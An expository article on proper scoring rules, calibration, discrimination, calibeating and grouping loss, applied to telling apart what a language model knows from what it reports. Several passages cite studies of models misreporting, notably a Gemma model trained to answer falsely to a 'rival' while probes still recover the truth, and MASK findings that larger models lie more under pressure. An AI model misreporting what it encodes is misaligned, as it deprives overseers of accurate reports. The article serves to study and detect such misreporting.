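# Separating What a Model Knows from What It Reports by Decomposing Proper Scores

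## Two explanations for a bad score

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots run on such models, and people often want a chatbot to give the probability that a claim is true or that its own answer is right. Once the facts are known, anyone can score these probabilities, as meteorologists score rain forecasts. A high probability for something false gets a bad score, and so does a low probability for something true.

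A model can get a bad average score for two reasons. It may lack the information needed to separate true claims from false ones, or it may have that information but state probabilities that express it badly, for example by being much too high. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that stated confidence depends both on whether the model internally registers its uncertainty and on whether it puts that uncertainty accurately into words.

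The difference matters for oversight because an ignorant model needs better information, while a model that misreports what it has encoded, by accident or by design, gives its overseers less than they could get from it. The gap between what models encode and what they report may also grow with capability. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) found across 27 models that those trained with more compute answered neutral factual questions more accurately but contradicted their own answers more often when a prompt pressured them to lie.

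Both explanations can apply to the same model. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, gave OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis and compared its stated chances of resolving them with the results. The stated chances averaged 0.617 and the observed success rate was 0.103, so the model was far too optimistic. But more often than not it gave higher chances to the problems it went on to resolve than to those it did not, so its stated chances contained some information about which problems it could resolve.

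### How a model gives a probability

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gave the model a question, four answer options and its own earlier answer, and asked it to choose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" (0.0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0). Other prompts ask for a number between 0 and 100. Researchers call confidence that a model reports in text "verbalized confidence."

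Verbalized confidence tends to cluster near the top of the scale. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol gave almost all its answers a confidence between 90 and 100. Its confidence in those answers averaged about 98, but only about 82 percent of them were right. Stated confidence also depends on how it is requested. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five small open models from the Qwen2.5 family for their confidence in three formats, and the rank correlation between any two formats never exceeded 0.25. One format asked for a number, and 13,121 of 15,000 replies were 90 or higher. Another let the models answer or pass, with one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for a pass. Answering has a higher expected score than passing whenever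 the chance of being right exceeds two thirds, yet the models passed on 26.8 percent of the questions for which they had stated 90 or more.

Token probabilities give a report that doesn't appear in the text. A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability that the model would write exactly that answer. Because this product shrinks as answers get longer, researchers often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead. Both numbers measure how readily the model produces a particular string, which can differ from the chance that the string is correct. For example, "Washington" and "George Washington" are the same answer, but the probability is divided between them.

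Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, avoided this difficulty by showing the model a question and a proposed answer, offering the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and reading off the probability of the first option, which they called P(True). Token scores also depend on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the preceding text. The mean token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer.

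Another approach is to ask the same question repeatedly. Models usually choose tokens partly at random, so a researcher can ask ten times and use the share of replies that agree as the probability. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that replies normally count as agreeing if they have the same meaning, even if the wording differs. Replies can agree and still be wrong, since a model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it all ten times. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) describes earlier work that addresses this problem by comparing answers across different models, because different models often make different mistakes.

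A probe produces a probability from the inside of the model. While a model processes text, each of its layers computes a hidden state for every token, that is, a long list of numbers from which the later layers work. A probe is a small classifier that predicts an outcome from this list. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the standard linear form,

p = σ(w·h + b),

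where h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights, b is a constant and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The researcher fits w and b on cases with known outcomes and then tests the probe on other cases. The result is therefore the researcher's reading of the model, made with the help of labels, and not something that the model itself reports.

Such readings can contain information that the output lacks. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested three open models on factual questions. In 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect candidate even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

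### What the probability is about

A report can be about whether a statement is true or whether the model's own answer is correct. The outcome is 1 or 0 in both cases, and for an honest model the two are often equivalent. They differ when a model has the correct answer but gives a false one.

Suppose a prompt tells a model that an access flag is 1, but the model has learned to give a certain questioner the opposite of the truth, so it answers 0. For the statement "the flag is 1", the outcome is 1, and a report that expressed the model's information would be close to 1. For the correctness of the answer "0", the outcome is 0, and a report based on the same information would be close to 0. A report of 0.05 would therefore score very well as the model's confidence in its answer, but very badly as its probability for the statement. Scoring the model's confidence in its answer does not penalize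 it for answering falsely.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built this game and used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, until it answered falsely on every evaluated trial with a "rival". A probe fitted on trials with both rivals and allies, using the flag's true value as the label, ranked all the held-out rival trials correctly. A probe fitted only on trials with allies ranked nearly all of those same trials in reverse. With allies, the truth and the required answer always match, so the data could not determine which one the probe would track. Because the prompt stated the flag's value, the first probe may have picked up a retained copy of the prompt. The result therefore shows that the truth was recoverable, but not that the model believed it.

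A false answer need not involve deception. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked models from the GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek families to choose which of two similar scientists matched a description containing one decisive fact. Many of the wrong choices came from models that answered the relevant factual questions correctly when asked them separately. In those cases, the wrong choice is poor evidence that the model lacked the knowledge.

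The model's judgement of its own answer is a further quantity that is easy to confuse with correctness. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, asked four models whether they believed their answers were correct and isolated the cases where they were mistaken. Probes trained to separate correct from incorrect answers often ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected, so correctness labels alone do not ensure that a probe measures correctness.

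### Scoring the reports

Let r be the report, y the outcome (1 or 0), and q the actual probability that y is 1, given the information available to the forecaster. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to each pair of r and y. The rule is proper if no report has a lower expected penalty than r = q, and strictly proper if every other report has a higher one. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit, and to John McCarthy, who first stated the general condition clearly in 1956.

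Some natural rules fail this condition. If the penalty is the absolute difference between r and y, a forecaster who thinks an event has probability 0.7 can lower their expected penalty by exaggerating, from 0.42 for reporting 0.7 to 0.30 for reporting 1.

The Brier score squares the distance. The penalty for one case is (r − y)², and the score of a model is the average over all cases, so that 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a constant report of 0.5 always gets 0.25. The expected penalty is

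q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r²
= (r − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term q(1 − q) does not depend on the report, and (r − q)² is zero only when the report equals the actual probability. The log score, the other common choice, is −ln r when the outcome is 1 and −ln(1 − r) when it is 0. It is also strictly proper, but it has no upper limit, so a report of 0 for something that turns out true gets an infinite penalty, compared with 1 under the Brier score.

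Under a proper score, a forecaster minimizes its expected penalty by reporting the probabilities that its information supports. Unless training has pushed a model toward minimizing this penalty, its reports may differ from those probabilities. This gap makes the second explanation of a bad score possible.

Researchers also measure single aspects of the reports, such as calibration. Reports are calibrated if outcomes occur as often as the reports indicate, so that among all cases with a report of 0.7, seven in ten have the outcome 1. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort the reports into bins, usually ten, find the gap between the average report and the outcome frequency in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of reports in its bin. For the conjectures that Khaitan and colleagues posed, the ECE was 0.513, almost exactly the difference between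 the average report and the success rate. The two values can be this close only if the reports were too high nearly everywhere on the scale.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly drawn case with outcome 1 has a higher report than a randomly drawn case with outcome 0, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means the reports rank the cases no better than chance, and 1 means they rank them perfectly. Since only the order matters, a model can overstate every probability without changing its AUROC.

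A signal can have a low ECE and still score poorly. On 842 questions, Ghosh and colleagues found that verbalized confidence had a lower ECE than agreement among sampled answers (0.033 against 0.068) but a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). The verbalized figures stayed near the overall rate of correct answers, which keeps ECE low but does little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

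### Two models with the same score

Suppose each statement in one half of a large set is true with probability 0.9, and each statement in the other half is true with probability 0.1, so half of all the statements are true. An ignorant model cannot tell the halves apart and reports 0.5 every time, which gives it a Brier score of 0.25.

An informed model can distinguish statements in the likely half from those in the unlikely half. It reports 0.9 for the likely statements, which is accurate, and 0.67 for the unlikely ones, which is far too high. By the formula above, the score per statement is 0.09 in the likely half and 0.09 + (0.67 − 0.1)², or about 0.415, in the unlikely half, for an average of 0.252. If its reports had been accurate in both halves, it would have scored 0.09.

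| Model | Reports | Brier score | Log score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | 0.5 throughout | 0.250 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Informed, inaccurate reports | 0.9 and 0.67 | 0.252 | 0.681 | 0.285 | 0.90 |
| Informed, accurate reports | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.090 | 0.325 | 0 | 0.90 |

The ignorant model and the informed model with inaccurate reports also get nearly the same log score, so the near-tie is not specific to squared error. ECE alone would rank the ignorant model as better.

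Ties also occur between real models. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had a Brier score of 0.103, although Claude answered 76.0 percent of the questions correctly and Gemini 82.7 percent. If each model had reported its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, Claude would have scored 0.182 and Gemini 0.143. Claude's actual reports improved on that baseline by more, which offset Gemini's higher accuracy.

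In the constructed example, ECE and AUROC together show which model is informed, but they are in different units and do not add up to the score. Splitting the score into miscalibration and discrimination puts both in the score's units. The split may not always separate ignorance from bad reporting, because it uses only reports and outcomes. If the informed model reported 0.5 for every statement, its reports and outcomes would be indistinguishable from those of the ignorant model, and so would every quantity computed from them.

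## How a proper score splits into miscalibration and discrimination

To split a score, a researcher first groups cases that have the same report. For each group, let r be the report, w the group's share of all cases, and c the share of its cases with outcome 1. The value c is the recalibrated report, the number the model would have had to give to match the group's outcomes. Let b be the base rate, the share of all cases with outcome 1.

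### Splitting the Brier score

Since every case in a group has the same report and a share c of them have outcome 1, the average penalty in the group is

c(1 − r)² + (1 − c)r²
= (r − c)² + c(1 − c).

This is the formula for the expected Brier penalty again, with the observed frequency c in place of the probability q. Averaging over the groups gives

Brier score = Σ w(r − c)² + Σ w c(1 − c).

The sum of w(r − c)² is the miscalibration (MCB), the average squared gap between reports and outcome frequencies. The sum of w c(1 − c) is the average variance of the outcomes within the groups. The variance of all the outcomes together, b(1 − b), always equals this average plus the variance of the group frequencies around the base rate:

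b(1 − b) = Σ w c(1 − c) + Σ w(c − b)².

Substituting this into the line before gives the split:

Brier score = Σ w(r − c)² − Σ w(c − b)² + b(1 − b)
= MCB − DSC + UNC.

The uncertainty (UNC) is the score of always reporting the base rate, so it depends on the cases, not the model. The discrimination (DSC) is zero if outcome 1 is equally common in every group, and it equals UNC, its maximum, if every group contains only 1s or only 0s. The value of the report r affects only the miscalibration (MCB), and DSC depends on which cases share a report, not on the number reported.

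The meteorologist Allan Murphy published this split in 1973. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) still uses his names for the parts: reliability, resolution and uncertainty. The name "reliability" can mislead, because a high value means poor calibration. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) calls the same parts miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty.

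Many authors split the score into only two terms, calibration plus refinement, where refinement is the average variance within the groups. The statisticians Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg developed this form in the early 1980s. Refinement equals UNC − DSC, so lower is better. When two models are tested on the same cases, the one with lower refinement also has higher DSC. This can fail when the cases differ, because UNC can differ too. If 5 percent of a set of claims are true, a model that always reports 0.05 has a refinement of 0.0475, which looks excellent, but its DSC is 0.

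In the earlier example of two models with nearly equal scores, the ignorant model reports 0.5 throughout, so all its cases form one group, whose outcome frequency is the base rate of 0.5. Its MCB and DSC are both 0. The informed model with inaccurate reports has two groups, one for each half of the statements. Its reports of 0.9 are accurate, and its reports of 0.67 go with an outcome frequency of 0.1, so

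The miscalibration term is MCB = ½ · 0² + ½ · (0.67 − 0.1)² ≈ 0.162, and the discrimination term is DSC = ½ · (0.9 − 0.5)² + ½ · (0.1 − 0.5)² = 0.16.

| Model | UNC | DSC | MCB | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | 0.250 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 |
| Informed, inaccurate reports | 0.250 | 0.160 | 0.162 | 0.252 |
| Informed, accurate reports | 0.250 | 0.160 | 0 | 0.090 |

The method works here. Recalibration cannot improve the ignorant model's score, while the informed model loses almost exactly as much through bad reporting as it gains from its information. Replacing its report of 0.67 with 0.1 would remove all of that loss. The method works only because the informed model gave the two halves different reports, even though one was badly wrong.

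Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, use the same two halves to analyze the ignorant model. Its constant report is perfectly calibrated, but it scores 0.16 worse than a forecaster who could tell the halves apart. They count this 0.16 as information lost between the input and the report, known as the grouping loss.

### The general form and the log score

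The split does not rely on squares. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, derives it for any strictly proper score and any finite number of possible outcomes. For two outcomes, let s(p, q) be the expected penalty for reporting p when the actual probability is q. Two further quantities follow from it:

e(q) = s(q, q)
d(p, q) = s(p, q) − e(q).

The entropy e(q) is the expected penalty that remains even for a perfect report. The divergence d(p, q) is the extra penalty for reporting p instead of q. A score is proper exactly when this divergence is never negative.

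In a group with report r and outcome frequency c, the average penalty is s(r, c), or e(c) + d(r, c). If the model had reported the base rate in that group, the average penalty would have been s(b, c), or e(c) + d(b, c). Averaged over all groups, s(b, c) comes to e(b), because an expected penalty is linear in the outcome frequency and the frequencies c average to b. The average of e(c) is therefore e(b) minus the average of d(b, c), and

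score = Σ w d(r, c) − Σ w d(b, c) + e(b)
= MCB − DSC + UNC.

MCB is how much the score would improve if the model replaced every report with its recalibrated version. DSC is how much better those recalibrated reports score than a constant report of the base rate. For the Brier score, d(p, q) is (p − q)² and e(q) is q(1 − q), which gives Murphy's formula.

For the log score,

e(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)
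d(p, q) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

These are the Shannon entropy and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, information theory's standard measures of uncertainty and of the difference between distributions. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) treats variance and Shannon entropy as two cases of one general measure of uncertainty, with variance corresponding to squared error and Shannon entropy to the log score.

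Under the log score, DSC is the average divergence of the group frequencies from the base rate. This equals the mutual information between report and outcome, which is how much learning the report reduces uncertainty about the outcome on average. This equality follows from the information-theoretic form of the split that Charpentier and Fernandes Machado derive.

| Model | UNC | DSC | MCB | Log score |
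|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | 0.693 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Informed, inaccurate reports | 0.693 | 0.368 | 0.356 | 0.681 |
| Informed, accurate reports | 0.693 | 0.368 | 0 | 0.325 |

The outcome of a statement in this set has 1 bit of uncertainty. The informed model's reports remove 0.53 bits of it, whether the model reports 0.67 or 0.1 for the unlikely half.

### Why calibration is no sign of knowledge

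A low MCB doesn't show that a model understands its subject. Foster and Hart (2022) give a weather example in *Calibeating*. Suppose it rains on every odd day and no even day. One forecaster says 100 percent on odd days and 0 percent on even days, and another says 50 percent every day. Both are calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25.

In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing even how often it rains, which the forecaster who always says 50 percent has to know. Their result applies when each outcome is revealed before the next forecast. It holds for every possible sequence of outcomes, including one chosen by an opponent who knows the forecaster's method.

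The forecaster has to randomize to guarantee calibration. If the opponent can predict the next forecast, they can choose rain whenever it is below 0.5 and no rain otherwise, so every group of forecasts differs from its outcome frequency by at least 0.5. *Calibeating for General Proper Losses* (Fichtl, Guzmán and Mehta, 2026) traces this impossibility result to a 1982 paper by Philip Dawid and credits Foster and Vohra with avoiding it with random forecasts.

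One way to do this uses a fixed list of permitted forecasts, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Each day the forecaster looks for a value on the list that has matched the frequency of rain on the days when they used it. If there is none, the list must contain two neighbouring values of which the lower has so far been too low and the higher too high. The forecaster picks one of the two at random, with chances that make the expected errors roughly cancel whatever the weather does. Foster and Hart prove that a procedure of this kind has an expected calibration score, which is the MCB of the Brier score, of at most

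δ² + N(ln t + 1)/t

after t days, where N is the number of permitted forecasts and every probability lies within δ of one of them. With the eleven values above, the limit after 10,000 days is about 0.014.

The procedure's only information about the weather is its own record of forecasts and outcomes, so good calibration can't distinguish an expert from someone running the procedure. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) draw the same conclusion in *Calibeating Made Simple*. A language model can achieve good calibration more easily, by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, which gives an MCB of 0. The verbalized confidence that Ghosh and colleagues measured came fairly close to that.

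### Refinement as a measure of expertise

Foster and Hart recommend judging experts by the Brier score rather than by calibration alone, because the score also includes refinement, which they treat as the sign of expertise. They describe forecasting as two tasks, sorting days into bins and assigning a probability to each bin. In the example where it rains on every odd day and never on even days, a forecaster who says 75 percent on odd days and 25 percent on even days sorts the days perfectly but gives both bins the wrong probability. The refinement score is 0, so the whole Brier score of 1/16 is miscalibration.

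Correcting the probability attached to each bin is easy, but sorting days into bins with different chances of rain requires knowledge of the weather. If rain comes independently each day with probability 0.5, no forecaster can keep the refinement score much below 0.25 in the long run. If rain nearly always lasts exactly two days, a forecaster who has noticed this can put the days after a first rainy day into one bin, where the chance of rain is, say, 90 percent, and the days after a second rainy day into another, where it is 10 percent. The variance in each of these bins is 0.09 instead of 0.25. This argument assumes that the forecaster uses few distinct probabilities compared with the number of days. If every forecast is different, each bin holds one day and the refinement score is 0 for any forecaster, so estimates from real data need binning or a smoothing method such as isotonic regression.

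Anyone can correct miscalibrated forecasts in hindsight. If it rained on 40 percent of the days with a forecast of 70 percent, changing each 70 to 40 removes the calibration error on those days and leaves the sorting of days unchanged. Foster and Hart ask whether someone can do this as the forecasts come in, without knowing future frequencies. They say that one forecaster "calibeats" another if the first's Brier score is lower than the second's by at least the second's calibration score, apart from an error that vanishes over time.

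Their procedure is very simple. Whenever the original forecaster gives a number, the second forecaster replaces it with the frequency of rain on the earlier days with that same number. A running frequency is a little worse than the final one, but the i-th day in a bin adds at most 1/i to the total penalty, and these fractions add up to only about ln n over n days. With N distinct forecasts over t days, the second forecaster's Brier score exceeds the original refinement score by at most

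N(ln t + 1)/t.

This holds for every sequence of forecasts and outcomes, even if the frequencies never converge. For the informed model that reports 0.9 and 0.67, N is 2, so after 1,000 statements its corrected reports score at most 0.016 above its refinement score of about 0.09.

Someone can use a model's discrimination (DSC) to get a better score without understanding the subject or looking inside the model. They need only the model's reports and, afterwards, each outcome. The guarantee is limited to distinctions already present in the reports.

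Three papers from 2026 extend the result beyond the Brier score. Chen and colleagues show that calibeating is as hard as the standard machine learning problem of making predictions one at a time while staying close to the best constant prediction in hindsight. Their method groups cases by the report they received and runs a separate learner on each group to match the best constant report for that group. For the Brier and log scores, the total excess penalty grows in proportion to the number of distinct reports times the logarithm of the number of cases. For bounded proper scores in general, it can grow faster, with the square root of the number of cases. They prove these rates are the best possible.

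That method may need different corrected reports for different scores. Fichtl and colleagues give a procedure that produces one sequence of reports that calibeats for a family of scores at once, including the Brier score, the log score and every proper score whose penalties change smoothly enough with the report. Users then don't have to decide in advance which of these scores matters.

In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) show that calibration under the Brier score carries over to every bounded proper score. The miscalibration under any such score is at most a constant times the square root of the Brier miscalibration, so it goes to zero whenever the Brier miscalibration does.

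Calibeating does not carry over to every proper score. Suppose the score is the error rate, with a report of at least 0.5 counted as a prediction of 1. Suppose also that outcomes alternate between 0 and 1, starting with 0, and that the original forecaster always reports the same number. The corrected forecast is the running frequency of 1s, which is exactly 0.5 before each 0 and just below 0.5 before each 1. It is therefore wrong every time and scores 1, although the original refinement score is at most 0.5. The running frequency fails here because the score jumps at 0.5, but it works for smoother scores. The log score also requires adding a small constant to each bin's counts, because a running frequency of 0 would bring an infinite penalty at the next 1.

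### When scores disagree about which model knows more

Calibeating can also fail to carry over from one proper score to another, because the scores can rank two models differently by refinement, and therefore by DSC. This limits the claim that DSC measures how much a model knows. The size of DSC can also depend on the score, but whether it is zero does not, as long as the score is strictly proper, because the divergence is then zero only if every group's outcome frequency equals the base rate.

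Bröcker identifies a condition under which all proper scores agree. One model's reports are sufficient for another's if someone who sees only the first model's reports could imitate the second's, if necessary by adding random noise, so that the imitations go with the outcomes in the same way as the real reports do. The simplest case is rounding: reports given to two decimal places are sufficient for the same reports rounded to one. If c₁ and c₂ are the two models' recalibrated reports for a case, the condition is that c₂ equals the average of c₁ over all cases with the same report from the second model. Bröcker proves that then

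DSC₁ − DSC₂ = average of d(c₂, c₁),

which is never negative. A model whose reports are sufficient for another's therefore has at least as much discrimination under every proper score.

Many pairs of models don't meet this condition. Suppose half of a set of statements are true and two models are perfectly calibrated. The first, a steady model, reports 0.8 for half of the statements and 0.2 for the other half. The second, a selective model, reports 1 for 15 percent of the statements, 0 for another 15 percent, and 0.5 for the remaining 70 percent.

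| Score | DSC of the steady model | DSC of the selective model |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.090 | 0.075 |
| Log score | 0.193 | 0.208 |
| Error rate | 0.300 | 0.150 |

The steady model discriminates better under the Brier score, but the selective model does better under the log score. Neither model's reports are sufficient for the other's. The steady model is never certain, so its reports cannot be converted into the selective model's reports of 0 and 1, which are always right. The selective model's reports cannot be converted into the steady model's either, because they support a correct guess for 65 percent of the statements, while the steady model's support one for 80 percent.

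The two scores disagree because they give different weight to the decisions for which each model is useful. As Dimitriadis and colleagues explain, every proper score for a true-or-false outcome is a weighted mixture of elementary scores, each of which measures the losses of someone who acts whenever the report exceeds a particular threshold. The steady model is useless to a person who checks every statement with a probability above 0.1, because both of its reports exceed 0.1 and they would check everything. With the selective model, they can skip the 15 percent of statements that are certainly false. For a person who acts at 0.5, the steady model is better, with errors on 20 percent of the statements compared with 35 percent for the selective model. The Brier score gives all thresholds equal weight, while the log score gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, where the selective model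 has its advantage.

Foster and Hart's *Proper Calibeating* gives a similar example. Over ten days, one forecaster uses only the probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, the other uses only 0, 0.5 and 1, and both are perfectly calibrated. The second has better refinement under the Brier score but slightly worse refinement under the spherical score, another bounded proper score.

Their example also shows that two forecasters can know different things. On the six days when one forecaster said 0.5, the outcome was 0 whenever the other said 0.2 and 1 whenever the other said 0.8. Together, the two forecasts determine the outcome on all ten days. Comparing the two DSC values would miss this, because it shows only which forecaster discriminates better alone. Foster and Hart therefore define a stronger goal, "complete calibeating", which requires the new forecasts to be accurate within every combination of the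 old forecast and the new one. Forecasts that meet this goal lose none of the information in the old forecasts, and this holds for all bounded proper scores. A forecaster can achieve it by running a separate calibration procedure for each value of the old forecast.

Disagreement between total scores, by contrast, can come from MCB alone. The informed model with inaccurate reports scores slightly worse than the ignorant model under the Brier score and slightly better under the log score. Its reports are sufficient for the ignorant model's constant 0.5, so its DSC is higher under both scores. The rankings differ only because the two scores penalize its inaccurate reports differently.

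Dimitriadis and colleagues found a more extreme case in forecasts of solar flares. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin's (0.184 against 0.193), but their log score was infinite, while Trinity's was 0.587. The Korean log score was infinite because at least one forecast gave probability 0 to what then happened. DSC cannot exceed UNC, which is finite, so the infinite penalty is entirely in MCB and does not measure how well the Korean forecasts separated days with flares from days without.

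Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so they think the score has to be chosen to suit the application. The choice does not affect how two forecasters rank if one has a lower elementary score at every threshold, because that forecaster is then better under every proper score. Dimitriadis and colleagues plot these elementary scores, and in the solar flare data the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's forecasts have a lower curve than the Korean ones at every threshold. Plotting the same curves for the recalibrated reports would compare discrimination alone.

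## What it means to know more than one reports

A model that reports 0.5 for every statement has a discrimination (DSC) of zero, even if something inside it separates true statements from false ones. To claim that such a model knows more than it reports, we have to compare how much its reports reveal about the outcomes with how much some richer source reveals.

Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, give every forecaster an information set of available data, expertise, theories and assumptions. They call a forecast ideal relative to an information set if it equals the probability of the outcome given that set. A constant forecast of 0.5 can be ideal for someone who has only the base rate, but far from ideal for someone who can tell likely statements from unlikely ones. In this sense, a model knows more than it reports if the probability of the outcome given its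 hidden state differs from the probability given its report alone.

### From report to hidden state to input

An information level specifies what a prediction may depend on. The report level contains only the number the model reported. The hidden-state level contains everything the model's layers had computed by the time it began the report, and the input level contains the whole prompt.

These levels are nested. As Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, a model's prediction of the next token depends only on the last layer's hidden state for the last token, so a report read off the token probabilities is a function of that state. In a deterministic model, the input determines every hidden state. *Before the Choice* (2026) concludes that hidden states cannot contain information that the input lacks, and that the open question is how the model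 represents and uses what the input contains.

Outcome 1 has a probability at each level. At the report level, it is the recalibrated report c. At the hidden-state level, it is qₕ, the share of cases with outcome 1 among all cases with the same hidden state. At the input level, it is qₓ, the share among all cases with the same input. Cases with the same report can have different hidden states, and c is the average of qₕ over those cases.

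The Brier score equals the miscalibration (MCB) plus the average of c(1 − c), the variance of the outcomes among cases with the same report. This variance has two parts: the variance that remains among cases with the same hidden state, and the variance of qₕ around c. Taking the same step from hidden state to input gives

Brier score = average of (r − c)²
+ average of (c − qₕ)²
+ average of (qₕ − qₓ)²
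+ average of qₓ(1 − qₓ).

The first line is MCB. The second is the loss from information in the hidden state that is missing from the report, and the third is the loss from information in the input that is missing from the hidden state. The last line is the uncertainty that remains even with the whole input.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove this chain for every proper score and any nested levels, with the divergence d in place of the squared differences and the entropy e(qₓ) in the last line. They apply it to the inputs and reports of classifiers, but the theorem also allows the hidden state as a level between them. Under the log score, the total loss between input and report is a conditional mutual information, which is how much, on average, someone who had already seen the report would still learn about the outcome from the input.

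The size of the last line depends on the questions. The wording of "Canberra is the capital of Australia" settles whether it is true, so qₓ is 1 and no uncertainty remains at the input level. If a model never learned the fact, the loss appears in the third line. For "it will rain in Canberra tomorrow", qₓ lies between 0 and 1, so some uncertainty remains. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado add a level for the state of the world behind the input, which attributes part of that uncertainty to information the input lacks. How much uncertainty counts as irreducible therefore depends on the richest level in the chain.

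### Grouping loss

The second and third lines together are the grouping loss. *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification* (Kull and Flach, 2015) defines it as the loss from giving the same report to cases with different true probabilities qₓ. *Calibrating sufficiently* (Tasche, 2021) suggests the name "information gap loss" and credits Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler with observing in 1977 that such a loss can remain when the reports are perfectly calibrated.

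For the Brier score, the grouping loss is the variance of the true probability among cases with the same report, averaged over all reports. *Beyond Calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) illustrates it with a calibrated classifier that gives a group of patients a cancer risk of 0.6. Sixty percent of the group have cancer, but the group could consist of two equally large subgroups, one in which everyone has cancer and one in which only 20 percent do. The variance within the group would then be 0.16.

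A classifier can be as accurate as possible and still report probabilities that differ from the true ones. Perez-Lebel and colleagues construct a perfectly calibrated classifier that reports only 0.2 or 0.7. Its reports are always on the same side of the decision threshold as the true probability, so no classifier could make fewer errors on these cases, but none of its reports equals the true probability.

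Kull and Flach work through an example with eight cases and two features. The true probability depends on the second feature and is 1 for two cases and 0.5 for the other six. The model uses only the first feature. It reports 0.9 for four cases, including the two certain ones, and 0.3 for the rest. Three of the first four cases and two of the last four have outcome 1, so the recalibrated reports are 0.75 and 0.5. The Brier score is

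0.250 = 0.031 (MCB) + 0.031 (grouping loss) + 0.188 (remaining uncertainty).

(Kull and Flach add up the penalties for both classes, so their figures are twice as large.) A second model reports 0.4 instead of 0.3, which roughly halves the MCB. The grouping loss stays the same, because it still gives the certain cases the same report as two of the uncertain ones.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado found the same pattern in simulated data, where they knew the true probabilities. Recalibration removed nearly all the miscalibration of three classifiers but left their grouping loss almost unchanged. Using a second input variable reduced the grouping loss, and rounding the reports increased it.

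Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Scores of Classifiers, Calibration is not Enough*, show how a model's design can limit what it can report. A decision tree sorts cases into end points called leaves and gives every case in a leaf the same report. Their smallest tree had five leaves, so it could give only five different reports, however widely the true probabilities varied.

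### What the three-part split leaves out

The ignorant model's constant report of 0.5, which Charpentier and Fernandes Machado use as an example, is perfectly calibrated but has a grouping loss of 0.16. This is the variance of the true probability, which is 0.9 in one half of the statements and 0.1 in the other:

½(0.5 − 0.9)² + ½(0.5 − 0.1)² = 0.16.

This calculation does not show where the model lost the information, because an ignorant model and a silent model both report 0.5 every time. The ignorant model's hidden states are unrelated to the two halves, so the loss occurs before the hidden state. The silent model's hidden states do separate the halves, so it loses the information later, between the hidden state and the report.

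| Model | MCB | Lost between hidden state and report | Lost between input and hidden state | Remaining uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant, reports 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.090 | 0.250 |
| Silent, reports 0.5 | 0 | 0.160 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.250 |
| Informed, reports 0.9 and 0.67 | 0.162 | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.252 |

The usual three-part split depends only on reports and outcomes, so its values are identical for the ignorant model and the silent model. Its uncertainty minus its discrimination, UNC − DSC, equals the sum of the three columns after MCB in the table. That sum includes the term for hidden knowledge, but reports and outcomes alone are not enough to separate it from ignorance or chance.

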